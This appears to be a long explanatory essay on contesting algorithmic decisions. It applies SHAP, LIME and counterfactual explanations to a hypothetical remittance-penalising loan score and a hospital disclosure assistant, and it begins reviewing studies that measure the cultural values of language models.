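The son might think the hospital should not use an assistant that ranks autonomy above family for all its patients, or he might think the assistant made a mistake about his mother. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these two complaints call for different information.

Justification, in this sense, concerns whether it is defensible for an organisation to use a model on everyone it affects. It has an epistemic part, which is mostly about reliability, and a moral part, which covers matters such as fairness and legitimacy. Ordinary people cannot check a model's reliability, so experts have to produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that this evidence exists. The burden of proof lies with the developers and the organisation.

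Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a particular decision it has already made, which includes asking for a review or a correction. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove one. The person affected must find the error herself, in a system run by people who may not want her to find it. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as doing another internship before reapplying.

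Counterfactual explanations suit recourse quite well, but Huang and Grote find them much less useful for contesting a decision. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers rejected applicants based on a personality test, and a lawsuit alleged discrimination. To contest his rejection, Behm would have needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have needed to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it did not. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports might be unable to use it to contest the decision.

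Their medical example requires even more knowledge. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would not have done so if he ate meat. This generally makes sense because a vegan diet often contains less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. To contest the prediction, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own disease, and connect them.

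Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Behm might have got an interview with a better score, more experience or a doctorate, and an employer that wanted to avoid trouble would mention the doctorate. Checking for discrimination with counterfactuals is laborious, because a model might still reject a woman who isn't white if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. If there are three characteristics that an employer must not use, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten characteristics there are 1,023.

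Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put their own "what if" questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. They would limit the number of questions, because someone who could ask indefinitely might reconstruct the model or infer private data. They admit that this would be expensive and leave open how much expense is reasonable. But they point out that if society instead relies only on independent safety testing or studies of overall effects, the individual loses her part in the process.

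With this arrangement, Elena's son could ask whether the assistant would have given the same advice if Elena had told her doctor to leave everything to her family. Either answer gives him grounds for a review. If the advice would have been the same, the assistant would be overriding her own choice, which even a believer in autonomy should recognise as an error. If it would have changed, then her wishes matter and nobody has asked about them.

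But suppose he asks whether the advice would change if only the family's wishes were different, and learns that it would not. The rule is then working as its designers intended. Huang and Grote hold that a counterfactual supports a challenge when it shows that the decision depends on something the relevant moral, institutional or legal framework forbids. A person can use such a framework to contest a decision, but if he objects to the framework itself, he has to ask for a justification of the system, and that justification has to work for someone with different values.

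### Reasons that everyone could accept

One proposal, which political philosophers call public reason, is to justify decisions only with reasons that people with different values share. Huang and Grote quote a version from Binns (2018), who requires that rules, institutions and decisions be "justifiable by common principles" and not depend on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. Huang and Grote apply it to public institutions, which exercise power over people who mostly cannot go elsewhere. A public hospital is plausibly one such institution.

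By this standard the assistant's reason looks doubtful, because many thoughtful people reject the claim that individual autonomy outranks a family's duty to protect its members. But the opposite claim fails for the same reason. If public reason excludes both, the doctor has no guidance, and she still has to say something when Elena asks about her scan. A defender of public reason could insist that only one of the claims is open to *reasonable* rejection, but then whoever defined "reasonable" would have decided the dispute.

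The best reply is to look for a more general principle. The doctor and the son may agree that nobody should force unwanted news on a dying woman or deceive her when she wants the truth. From there they could reach Blackhall and colleagues' recommendation that physicians ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or would prefer their families to do so. Elena might well choose to leave things to her son. The assistant could recommend asking her without deciding whether autonomy or family matters more in general.

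Asking Elena who should decide is not perfectly neutral, because it gives her the authority to settle that question. A strict defender of the family could also object that the question will frighten her, since doctors rarely ask it of people with minor illnesses. A hospital could reduce this fear by asking every patient on admission, before anybody knows the diagnosis. The objection to giving Elena that authority remains, but her son now has to defend the much less appealing position that she shouldn't even choose whether to take part in the decision.

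Under a related proposal, known as design publicity, developers would publish the value judgments in a system along with the evidence that it works. Huang and Grote mention model cards as a partial template for this. These short documents describe a system's performance and can also record the value-based choices behind it. The card for Elena's assistant might state that the system places a competent patient's access to information above her relatives' wishes unless she has asked otherwise. The son would learn more about his real disagreement from this than from any explanation of the single piece of advice, and he would learn it before the conflict arose.

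Publishing a value does not make it acceptable, and a family with only one hospital nearby gains little from knowing in advance that it will disagree. The developer may not know what ranking the model learned in training. Still, a published rule gives patients' groups and hospital boards something specific to oppose, and lets anyone complain when the system departs from it. The proposal makes it easier to debate values in public, but does not resolve the disagreement.

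### Different justifications for different groups

If no single reason will satisfy everyone, an organisation could give different people different reasons. Kasirzadeh (2019) argues in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* that people interpret an explanation through their own background goals and norms, so the suitable explanation of a decision may vary with the audience. Suitable justifications could vary in the same way. For example, someone who believes in autonomy might accept that the doctor should tell Elena because the information is hers, while her son might accept it because her family can look after her better if they no longer have to pretend.

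The obvious danger is manipulation, since a company could generate whatever argument each customer was likely to find persuasive. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models were becoming better at tailoring convincing explanations to particular people. The defence is to keep the two kinds of reason clearly separate. The doctor can tell the son that the assistant gave its advice because Elena is competent, and then offer her own argument for accepting it, based on his values. He can see which statement describes the assistant and which is meant to persuade him. Politicians of different faiths often support the same law for different reasons without being dishonest.

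This works only if the son's values really do support telling her. If they don't, a more thorough pluralist would have the assistant vary its advice as well as its reasons, recommending openness to some families and discretion to others according to their culture. An oncology case published by CancerNetwork shows how that can go wrong. Mrs. K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother, had advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asked the oncologist not to tell her how serious it was, and explained that in their culture her husband and his rabbi would decide what she should know. But when her family was out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know what was happening. An assistant that deferred to her culture would have advised withholding the information she was asking for.

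The survey by Blackhall and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how little accuracy would improve if an assistant chose its advice by ethnicity. Across four ethnic groups of equal size, about 54% of respondents thought that a doctor should tell a dying patient her prognosis. An assistant that followed the majority view in each group would agree with about 62% of respondents and contradict more than a third. On whether to tell her the diagnosis, following each group's majority would raise agreement only from 72% to 73%. Respondents were giving their opinion about patients in general, and may have wanted something different for themselves.

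National differences can also be smaller than their reputation suggests. According to *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, a 2025 review, a comparison of cancer doctors that dealt at least partly with sick children found that 16.3% of those in Japan would leave disclosure to the family, against 6.9% in the United States. An assistant that treated deference to the family as the Japanese norm would misdescribe most of the Japanese doctors.

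A pluralist can accept all this and use culture differently, as a reason to ask patients what they want and a guide to how to ask. In the 2022 study of patients' preferences, families from Indian, Filipino, Chinese and Italian backgrounds described the Western way of breaking bad news as "too abrupt" and "terrifying". These complaints are about manner, and a doctor can address them without withholding anything from a patient who wants to know. A patient can also make decisions with her relatives, or ask them to decide for her, and both are compatible with her autonomy. The two ethics conflict only when the family decides against her wishes, as Mrs. K. M.'s family tried to do. The pluralist then has to choose whose values count as the group's, and the relatives who speak for the group may be the ones with the most power over the patient.

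### Fair procedure and the right to contest

People often accept a decision they think is wrong if they think it was reached fairly, as the losers of an election do. An organisation could therefore offer everybody a fair way to object instead of looking for a justification that everybody accepts. Huang and Grote describe a broad account of contestability by Alfrink and colleagues (2023), who see it as a continuing relationship in which people can bring in a human to guard against mistaken or unjust automated decisions. The GDPR already lets people bring in a human in some cases.

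In Elena's hospital, this might mean that the son could bring his objection to a small committee before the doctor acted on the assistant's advice. The committee would include people who understood his view from their own experience. It could depart from the advice, and it would give him its reasons. If the same objection kept coming up, it could also recommend changing the assistant's instructions. Timing matters more here than in most disputes because a doctor cannot take back the news that a patient is dying, whereas a lender can reverse a refusal. Winning an appeal afterwards would not have helped Mrs. Y's family.

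Procedures also have values built into them, and the most awkward one here concerns who may use them. If only Elena can object, the hospital treats her as an individual and her relatives as outsiders. If her son can object, the hospital must already have told him about her illness, perhaps without her consent, and treats the family as a party to the decision. A committee of doctors who share the designers' outlook might also listen to him politely every time and never change anything. The hearings would then add to the hospital's authority, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear explanations do.

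A defender of fair procedure can concede that no procedure is neutral but reply that this one lets people challenge its rules, including the rule about who may object, which they cannot do with a justification they simply receive. A hospital could partly test the charge that the procedure is an empty ritual by publishing how often its committee departs from the assistant's advice and in whose favour. If the committee had never departed from that advice in several hundred cases, it would need to explain why.

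The procedural answer requires less agreement than public reason does, and it doesn't assume that people share the opinions of their ethnic group. It also depends on the other proposals. The son needs a published account of the assistant's values to know what to object to, and the committee needs some reasons that both sides recognise, or its decision will be no more than a vote. The committee would probably tell the doctor to ask Elena how much she wants to know. If the son believes that nobody should ask a dying woman that question, he will lose, and whether he accepts the loss will depend on how much he values a fair hearing compared with the duty he thinks he owes her.

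## Technical tests of feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

Elena's son could argue with the hospital's assistant because he knew its advice depended on her competence. A bank's model usually produces only a number, so the bank needs a separate method to find out what the number depended on. Researchers test such methods on models whose workings they already know. These tests can show whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether it reveals a value assumption in the model, but not what a refused borrower would think of it.

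The simplest test case is a model that anyone can check by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this, with both amounts in thousands of euros a year:

score = 40 + income − 1.5 × money sent to relatives

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. Teresa earns 28 and sends 10 to her parents abroad, so her score is 40 + 28 − 15 = 53 and the lender refuses her. Each euro she sends home lowers her score one and a half times as much as a euro of income raises it. The lender would probably defend this weighting as a prediction, since money that has left the country cannot repay a loan. Teresa might reply that someone who has supported her parents every month for ten years is the kind of person who pays what she owes.

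### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when she joins each possible group of colleagues.

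*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

1. Start from the model's average output for a reference group, which represents knowing nothing about the person.
2. Fill in the person's own values one at a time, and record how much the output changes with each.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes that belong to each input.

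In symbols, the attribution of input *i* in a model with *M* inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in *S*, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* have the person's own values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

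The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducted 10 points from anyone who earned less than 30 and sent more than 5, and we compare Teresa with a person who earns 30 and sends 2. If her income goes in first, it lowers the score by 2, and the money she sends then lowers it by 12 plus the extra 10. If the money goes in first, it lowers the score by 12, and her income then lowers it by 2 plus the extra 10. SHAP averages the two orders, giving −7 for income and −17 for money sent, which splits the extra 10 points equally between them.

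Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a separate effect for each input, only SHAP has three desirable properties. The attributions sum to the model's output, an absent input receives zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof gave SHAP much of its authority, but it does not determine which reference group to start from.

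### The choice of a reference group

For a linear score with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the reference average. Teresa's lender could choose among several reference groups. The averages below are invented.

| Reference group | Average income | Average sent | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to money sent |
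|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 30 | 2 | 67 | −2 | −12 |
| Teresa's immigrant community | 24 | 9 | 50.5 | +4 | −1.5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 27 | 4 | 61 | +1 | −9 |

In every row, the average score and the two attributions add up to 53. Teresa scores 14 points below the national average, almost entirely because of what she sends her parents. Compared with her own community, she earns well, sends about the usual amount and scores 2.5 points above average. Changing the comparison group reverses the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and the refusal stay the same.

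The lender has to decide whose life counts as normal, which is a value judgment. Teresa's support for her parents is a deviation from the national average but ordinary in her community. Using the community average as the reference may therefore seem more respectful, but it hides most of the penalty. When everyone in the reference group sends money home, the group's average score already includes the deduction, and Teresa is unlikely to look for it there. That average, 50.5, is well below the pass mark, so the lender would refuse a typical member of her community, and Teresa would learn more from knowing this than from either of her attributions.

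American credit law lets lenders choose which group to compare a refused applicant with. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, which suggests two ways to identify the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If all applicants resemble the country as a whole, Teresa's income would be a reason for her refusal by one method and a point in her favour by the other. The paper adds that it is unclear whether firms use these methods.

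The reference group also matters in real data, though the effect is smaller. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) examines a rejected borrower with a high income, using a five-input model trained on records from Lending Club, an online lender. The model put the borrower's risk of default at 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applications. When the borrower was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applications only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases. But a borrower who saw only the comparison with all applications would have concluded that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

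Merrick and Taly found another problem in a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a very small average attribution, yet it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons behind that average. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so these effects cancelled out. Something similar could happen to Teresa if her reference group mixed people who send nothing with people who send far more than she does.

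Software can choose the reference group, but someone still has to judge which features it should use. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes sorting the training data into clusters of similar people and comparing a person with one cluster. If the lender includes money sent abroad in the sorting, Teresa will probably be grouped with other people who send it, and her attribution for it will shrink.

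The way a programmer codes a category can change an explanation. Chen and colleagues took a linear model that used height, weight and gender, and explained its output for a man by comparing him with a person whose inputs were all zero. His gender had an attribution of 0 when male was coded as zero and −10 when male was coded as one, although the two models were equivalent. Comparing him with the average person removed the discrepancy, but the average person in such data is half male and half female. Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral point of comparison always exists.

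### LIME and its neighbourhood

LIME, described in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a model's output for a single case without needing an average person as a reference point. It creates many variations of the case, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula may use only a limited number of inputs, to keep the explanation readable.

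The lender's score is already linear, so applying this procedure to invented applicants who earn and send slightly different amounts from Teresa would recover weights of about 1 for income and −1.5 for money sent. These weights are more useful than any row of the table above because they show how heavily the lender counts money given to family relative to money earned.

However, LIME requires other choices, such as how close a neighbour must be. If the method explains the lender's yes or no instead of the score, and the lender would refuse all of Teresa's invented neighbours, both weights will be zero. Someone also has to choose the terms of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation made up only of patches of the picture cannot express this, because the tone is everywhere. Similarly, if the lender's records combined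 money for relatives with gambling and restaurant bills as "other outgoings", LIME could report the weight correctly without revealing that it concerned her family.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a program that sorted internet posts about religion into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test cases. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned a quirk of its training data and would have failed on other data.

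Anyone could see that flaw, because nobody thinks the word "Posting" has anything to do with atheism. A value assumption is harder to notice. If a loan officer thinks prudent people save before sending money to relatives, a negative weight on such transfers will look to her like evidence that the model works. The method can show her the assumption, but she will question it only if she does not share it.

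### Counterfactuals and family duty

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by stating the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it had they earned £45,000. A program can find such a change by trying altered versions of the application, discarding those the model still rejects, and keeping the one closest to the original.

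Teresa needs 7 more points. She would get them if her income were 35, or if she sent her relatives about 5.3 instead of 10. Combinations would also work, such as an income of 31 with about 7.3 sent.

To find the smallest change, the program needs a common scale for different inputs. Barocas and colleagues report that most technical papers divide each change by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical person in the data lies from the middle value. Suppose this is 10 for income and 2 for money sent in the lender's national data. Earning 7 more is then a change of 0.7 units and sending 4.7 less is a change of 2.3, so Teresa will receive the advice to earn more. In data from a branch in her neighbourhood, where incomes are more alike and remittances vary more, the figure might be 5 for both. The changes are then 1.4 and 0.9, and the advice will be to send less. The advice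 would have come from the spread of other people's finances, without anyone at the lender considering what Teresa owes her parents. Barocas and colleagues call this basis somewhat arbitrary from the point of view of the person who has to act on the advice.

A lender that deliberately chooses which explanation to give has to take a view on family duty. If it tells Teresa that she would have got the loan by sending 4,700 euros less, it treats her parents' support as spending she could cut. Someone who regards the duty as binding can no more act on that advice than change her age. If the lender tells her only that she needed to earn 7,000 euros more, it doesn't suggest cutting the support, but it conceals that it counted the duty against her. She may prefer the advice about income for planning her next application, but she needs the explanation about family support if she wants to contest the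 refusal.

Barocas and colleagues argue that a change should be measured by the money, effort or time it requires of the person, which differs between people. One applicant can stop sending money because her brother will take over, while another's mother would go without medicine if the money stopped. The lender would have to ask about such things to tailor its explanation. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a company that wants to respect people's choices must either guess what matters to them or pry into their lives.

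A counterfactual can also be wrong about what would happen if the person followed it, because it changes one input and holds the others fixed, while in life they often change together. Barocas and colleagues mention a borrower who finds a better-paid job but loses points for length of employment. In Teresa's family, the custom might be to send home a fixed share of earnings, about 36% in her case. Each additional 1,000 euros of income would then add only about 0.46 points, because part of it would go to her parents. She would reach 60 points with an income of about 43,000 euros, not 35,000. The lender's statement that 35,000 would have been enough is true of its formula, but it assumes that a raise belongs only to the person who earns it.

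Wachter and colleagues recognised that the closest change may not be the most helpful and suggested offering several different ones. Teresa could then choose for herself, but somebody still has to select the list. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could pick the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable interest rate. Huang and Grote, using a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call such selection "explanation hacking". They would let a rejected applicant rely on a counterfactual that reveals a forbidden factor even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

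### What the pass mark conceals

The lender's pass mark of 60, like the threshold that ruled out Nora, depends on how the lender weighs two kinds of error. Let *q* be the chance that an applicant defaults, *B* the lender's gain from a repaid loan, and *L* its loss from a default. By the same reasoning as in Nora's case, the lender can expect to gain from a loan when *q* is less than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the limit is 1/5, or 20%. Suppose the lender estimates that 20% of people with a score of 60 would default, and 25% of people with Teresa's score of 53. It set the pass mark at 60 because the estimated default rate there equals the limit.

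This calculation includes nothing for the three in four applicants like Teresa who would have repaid. The lender loses its profit on them, but they lose a car, a course or a deposit on a flat. Suppose the lender decided that wrongly refusing a good applicant does harm equal to *B*. Refusing someone would then have an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *B*, and the lender should approve whenever the expected gain from lending, on the left, is greater than the expected result of refusing, on the right:

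(1 − q) × B − q × L > −(1 − q) × B

This holds when *q* is less than 2*B* / (2*B* + *L*), which is one third if *L* is still 4*B*. Teresa's 25% is now below the limit, so she gets the loan. Her score has not changed, and its attributions against the national average are still −2 and −12, whether or not the lender counts the harm to her.

An attribution can take account of the pass mark if it explains the decision instead of the score. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that the most important feature, and even whether a feature counted for or against a person, could depend on whether they explained a probability, a mathematical transformation of it or the final acceptance or rejection. In Teresa's case, the pass mark is 60, and an applicant with the national average income and remittances passes with a score of 67. Whichever change is made first,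 switching that applicant's income to Teresa's doesn't affect the decision, while switching the remittances to hers turns approval into refusal. SHAP therefore attributes the refusal entirely to her remittances. If the pass mark were 66, either change alone would be enough for a refusal, and SHAP would attribute it equally to income and remittances.

The lender could therefore make income look either irrelevant or as important as family support by moving the pass mark, without changing the score. Teresa could not learn from either explanation why the lender chose that pass mark, or that it gave no weight to the harm of wrongly refusing her.

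### Disagreement between methods

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their day-to-day work. The study called for evaluation measures that would help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Three years later, Garouani and colleagues still found no concrete way to establish whether one attribution method was better than another, even for methods as similar as LIME and its variant xLIME.

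Explanations can differ even between versions of SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the many ways of applying the Shapley value give such different results that the proof of its uniqueness loses its meaning. The versions differ mainly in how they handle an input whose value is treated as unknown. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common approaches: drawing the missing values at random from the data, drawing them only from cases that match what is known about the person, and deriving them from a model of cause and effect.

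The difference matters most when inputs are correlated, as they usually are when culture is involved. Suppose a fifth of applicants are immigrants, who each send home 10, and the rest send nothing, so the average is 2. The lender's file records whether someone is an immigrant, but the formula ignores it. If the method draws missing values at random, it attributes −12 to the money Teresa sends and 0 to her being an immigrant. If it draws them from matching cases, either input can be inferred from the other, so the method splits the −12 equally and attributes −6 to each.

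Both results are defensible because they answer different questions. The lender did not use Teresa's immigrant status, but its formula still works against people like her. An auditor who wants to know what the formula does should draw the values at random, while one who suspects indirect discrimination may want the matching cases.

Filling in missing values from matching cases can also hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagined a removals company with a model that hires every man and no women. In their data, 10% of applicants were women, none of them good lifters, 50% were men who lifted well, and 40% were men who did not. For a man who lifted well, the original form of SHAP gave sex and lifting ability the same attribution, 0.05, although the model did not use lifting ability. Drawing the missing values at random gave 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. An inspector who saw only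 the original attributions might have concluded that the company cared about strength.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and recommends attributing to groups of inputs instead. This may be more accurate, but someone must decide which inputs to group. If the lender grouped income with money sent to relatives under "household finances", Teresa would get a single attribution of −14 against the national average, which would hide the penalty for supporting her parents.

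These technical disputes reflect different ideas of what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. The simplest reports how the output responds to small changes in the input, and so treats the explanation as a fact about the network. Integrated Gradients explains an input only in relation to a reference point. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of terms that add up to roughly the output, and its inventors supported it largely by showing that the resulting pictures looked right. The paper also discusses HINT, which trains a system so that its explanations resemble the parts of an image that human annotators marked as important.

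When people judge an explanation method by whether its results look right, their verdict depends on who they are. If annotators from one country marked which parts of a loan file matter, a system trained on those marks would learn to give explanations that make sense to them. Teresa might find such an explanation strange for reasons that have little to do with whether it is faithful. Mattioli and colleagues also warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair system look fair.

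### Limits that no better software removes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of this trouble is unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and the reference average. It is linear if, whenever the model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

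For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a person using such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at some basic questions about how the model behaves near her own case. These include whether increasing an input would raise or lower her score, and whether the model responds to that input at all. The attributions don't settle these questions because many models produce exactly the same attributions but behave in opposite ways.

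A rival lender shows how this can happen. Its formula treats income as Teresa's lender does, but it deducts points differently for money sent home. Compared with someone who sends 2,000 euros, an applicant loses points steadily as she sends more, up to 16 points at 8,000 euros. Beyond that, she regains 2 points for each additional 1,000 euros, perhaps because people in the rival's data who sent very large sums had steady jobs. Teresa sends 10,000 euros, so she loses 16 points and regains 4. Her attribution for money sent is −12 and her score is 53, the same as at the first lender.

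If she cut what she sends from 10 to 9, her score would rise by 1.5 points at the first lender and fall by 2 at the rival, where she could get the loan by sending 13.5. She cannot tell from her attributions alone which lender she is dealing with. The attributions depend partly on how the formula treats people who send far less than she does, which reveals little about what would happen if she changed her own payments slightly.

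The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions mislead people about every complex model. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models like Teresa's original score, but they also found failures when they tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem is not confined to contrived formulas. Researchers have relied on the inferences that the theorem undermines. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero attributions to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

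Their remedy is for a person to decide exactly what she wants to know and then test it by querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether sending less would help, Teresa needs her score with remittances of 9, 8, 7 and so on. With those scores, she would not need an attribution. This gives technical support to Huang and Grote's proposal that people should be able to ask a model their own "what if" questions. Repeated querying requires access to the model, however, which a lender may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets.

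### When the target is the problem

Querying a model repeatedly can show how it behaves but not whether it predicts the right thing. The best-known example is the healthcare algorithm that used cost as a measure of need. Huang and Grote, who cite 2019 work on the algorithm by Obermeyer and colleagues, treat health need as a latent construct, which means that nobody can measure it directly and developers have to choose a proxy. Their other two examples are using a school's past results to estimate a student's ability and using a defendant's recent criminal history to estimate his risk of reoffending. The second proxy penalises people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

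A hypothetical example shows how an accurate explanation can fail to reveal that a programme uses cost to measure need. Two patients have the same kidney disease at the same stage. One lives near a hospital, and her care costs 9,000 euros a year. The other lives two hours away and misses appointments, and her care costs 6,000 euros. A programme offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is above 8,000 euros, and presents the prediction as a "need score". When the second patient asks why she did not qualify, a feature attribution might correctly list her few hospital visits and small bills as the reasons, which would sound like good news about her health.

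This explanation could pass every technical test described above. It is faithful, the reference group may be sensible, and another method might well produce a similar explanation. A counterfactual would come closer to exposing the mistake of treating cost as need, provided that it was stated in the original unit, euros. If the hospital told the patient that she would have qualified had her care cost 2,000 euros more, she might well ask what that had to do with being ill. The same statement would no longer seem odd if the hospital converted the euros into points on a need score.

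Huang and Grote propose construct validation as the remedy, which means checking whether the stand-in measures what it is supposed to measure. For the kidney patients, an auditor could take people with equal need scores and compare how ill their doctors judge them to be. If those who live far from a hospital are consistently sicker at the same score, the target is flawed. This check requires medical information from outside the model and records of many patients. Neither patient could discover the problem from an explanation of her own score, however good.

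### What design documents can add

If the hospital had published a page stating that its need score predicted cost, a patient could have objected without any statistics. Here is how a design document compares with the two kinds of explanation for Teresa's loan.

| Value judgment | Attribution | Counterfactual | Design document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to relatives counts against an applicant | Visible, unless the reference group also sends a lot | Visible only if the lender reports that change | Visible, possibly with a reason |
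| A default is four times as bad as a repaid loan is good | Hidden | Hidden, though its effect on the required change is visible | Visible if the lender writes it down |
| The harm of wrongly refusing someone counts for nothing | Hidden | Hidden | Visible only if the lender has thought about it |
| The national average is the normal case | Visible if the lender names the reference group | Hidden in the scale that decides which change is smallest | Visible if the document covers the explanation method too |

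The last row suggests that lenders could easily improve the attributions they give people by stating the reference group next to the numbers and explaining why they chose it. Merrick and Taly go further and want the person who receives the explanation to choose the reference group. Teresa could then compare herself with her community, with the country and with the people who got the loan, and see how much the attributions change.

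Existing documents rarely do this much. Huang and Grote observe that model cards normally report only the type of model and how well it performs. From such a card, Teresa might learn that her lender's score separates good borrowers from bad ones with high accuracy, but she would learn nothing about her parents. Huang and Grote suggest adding a summary of the features that matter most on average, so people know which questions to ask.

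Companies have reasons to write as little as possible. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any form of explanation that would eventually reveal the whole model, and rejected applicants could also use a frank document in a lawsuit. A developer may also leave out an assumption because it seems too obvious to mention. For example, an engineer who has never sent money to a relative might describe the formula as a measure of "disposable income" and see no value judgment in it.

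A general document also cannot catch a mistake about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong figure for her debts. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the debt figure. They conclude that the bank should simply show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

A design document may be most useful as a set of claims that outsiders can test. If Teresa's lender wrote that it ignored money sent to relatives, an auditor could change that figure in a few hundred applications and see whether the scores moved. If it wrote that it treated a default as four times as bad as a repaid loan is good, the auditor could look at people who scored exactly 60. A lender following that rule should lend down to the score at which about 20% of borrowers default. If only 10% of those who scored 60 defaulted, the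 rule *B* / (*B* + *L*) would imply that the lender was treating a default as nine times as bad. The lender might have an innocent reason, such as a shortage of money to lend, but it would have to give that reason, and Teresa could dispute a specific number.

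## Experiments that look for values inside language models and their training data

Teresa's loan formula has a term that makes a deduction for money sent to relatives, so an auditor can find it. Elena's hospital assistant has no term for family duty. Its developers trained a large network to predict text, then adjusted it using people's judgments of its answers. If the assistant ranks autonomy above family, that ranking may have emerged from training without anyone writing it down. Researchers look for such rankings in a model's answers, its internal activity and its training data.

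### Measuring values from a model's answers

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire that people have already answered, usually the World Values Survey, and check which country's answers are closest to the model's. The survey's seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Respondents rated how important God is in their lives, for example, and the average in China was 2.8 out of 10.

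*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarises the recurring findings of such studies. Models' answers resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, even when researchers ask in another language. Naming a country or using its language moves the answers only part of the way towards those of people there. There are exceptions, such as a study the paper cites in which GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire based on Hofstede's work matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

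Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked how stable such results are. They put ten survey questions to twelve models and placed the answers on a map that also shows 88 countries. One axis of the map runs from an emphasis on survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half. The other two refused too often. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer, under any wording, whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable. The map cannot show refusals, although they may reflect a value judgment by the developers.

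A model's exact position was much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 versions of the instructions that came before each question, ten in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. Changing the tone moved one model, Mistral 7B, by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, while another hardly moved at all. For each model and question they calculated

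noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread across models

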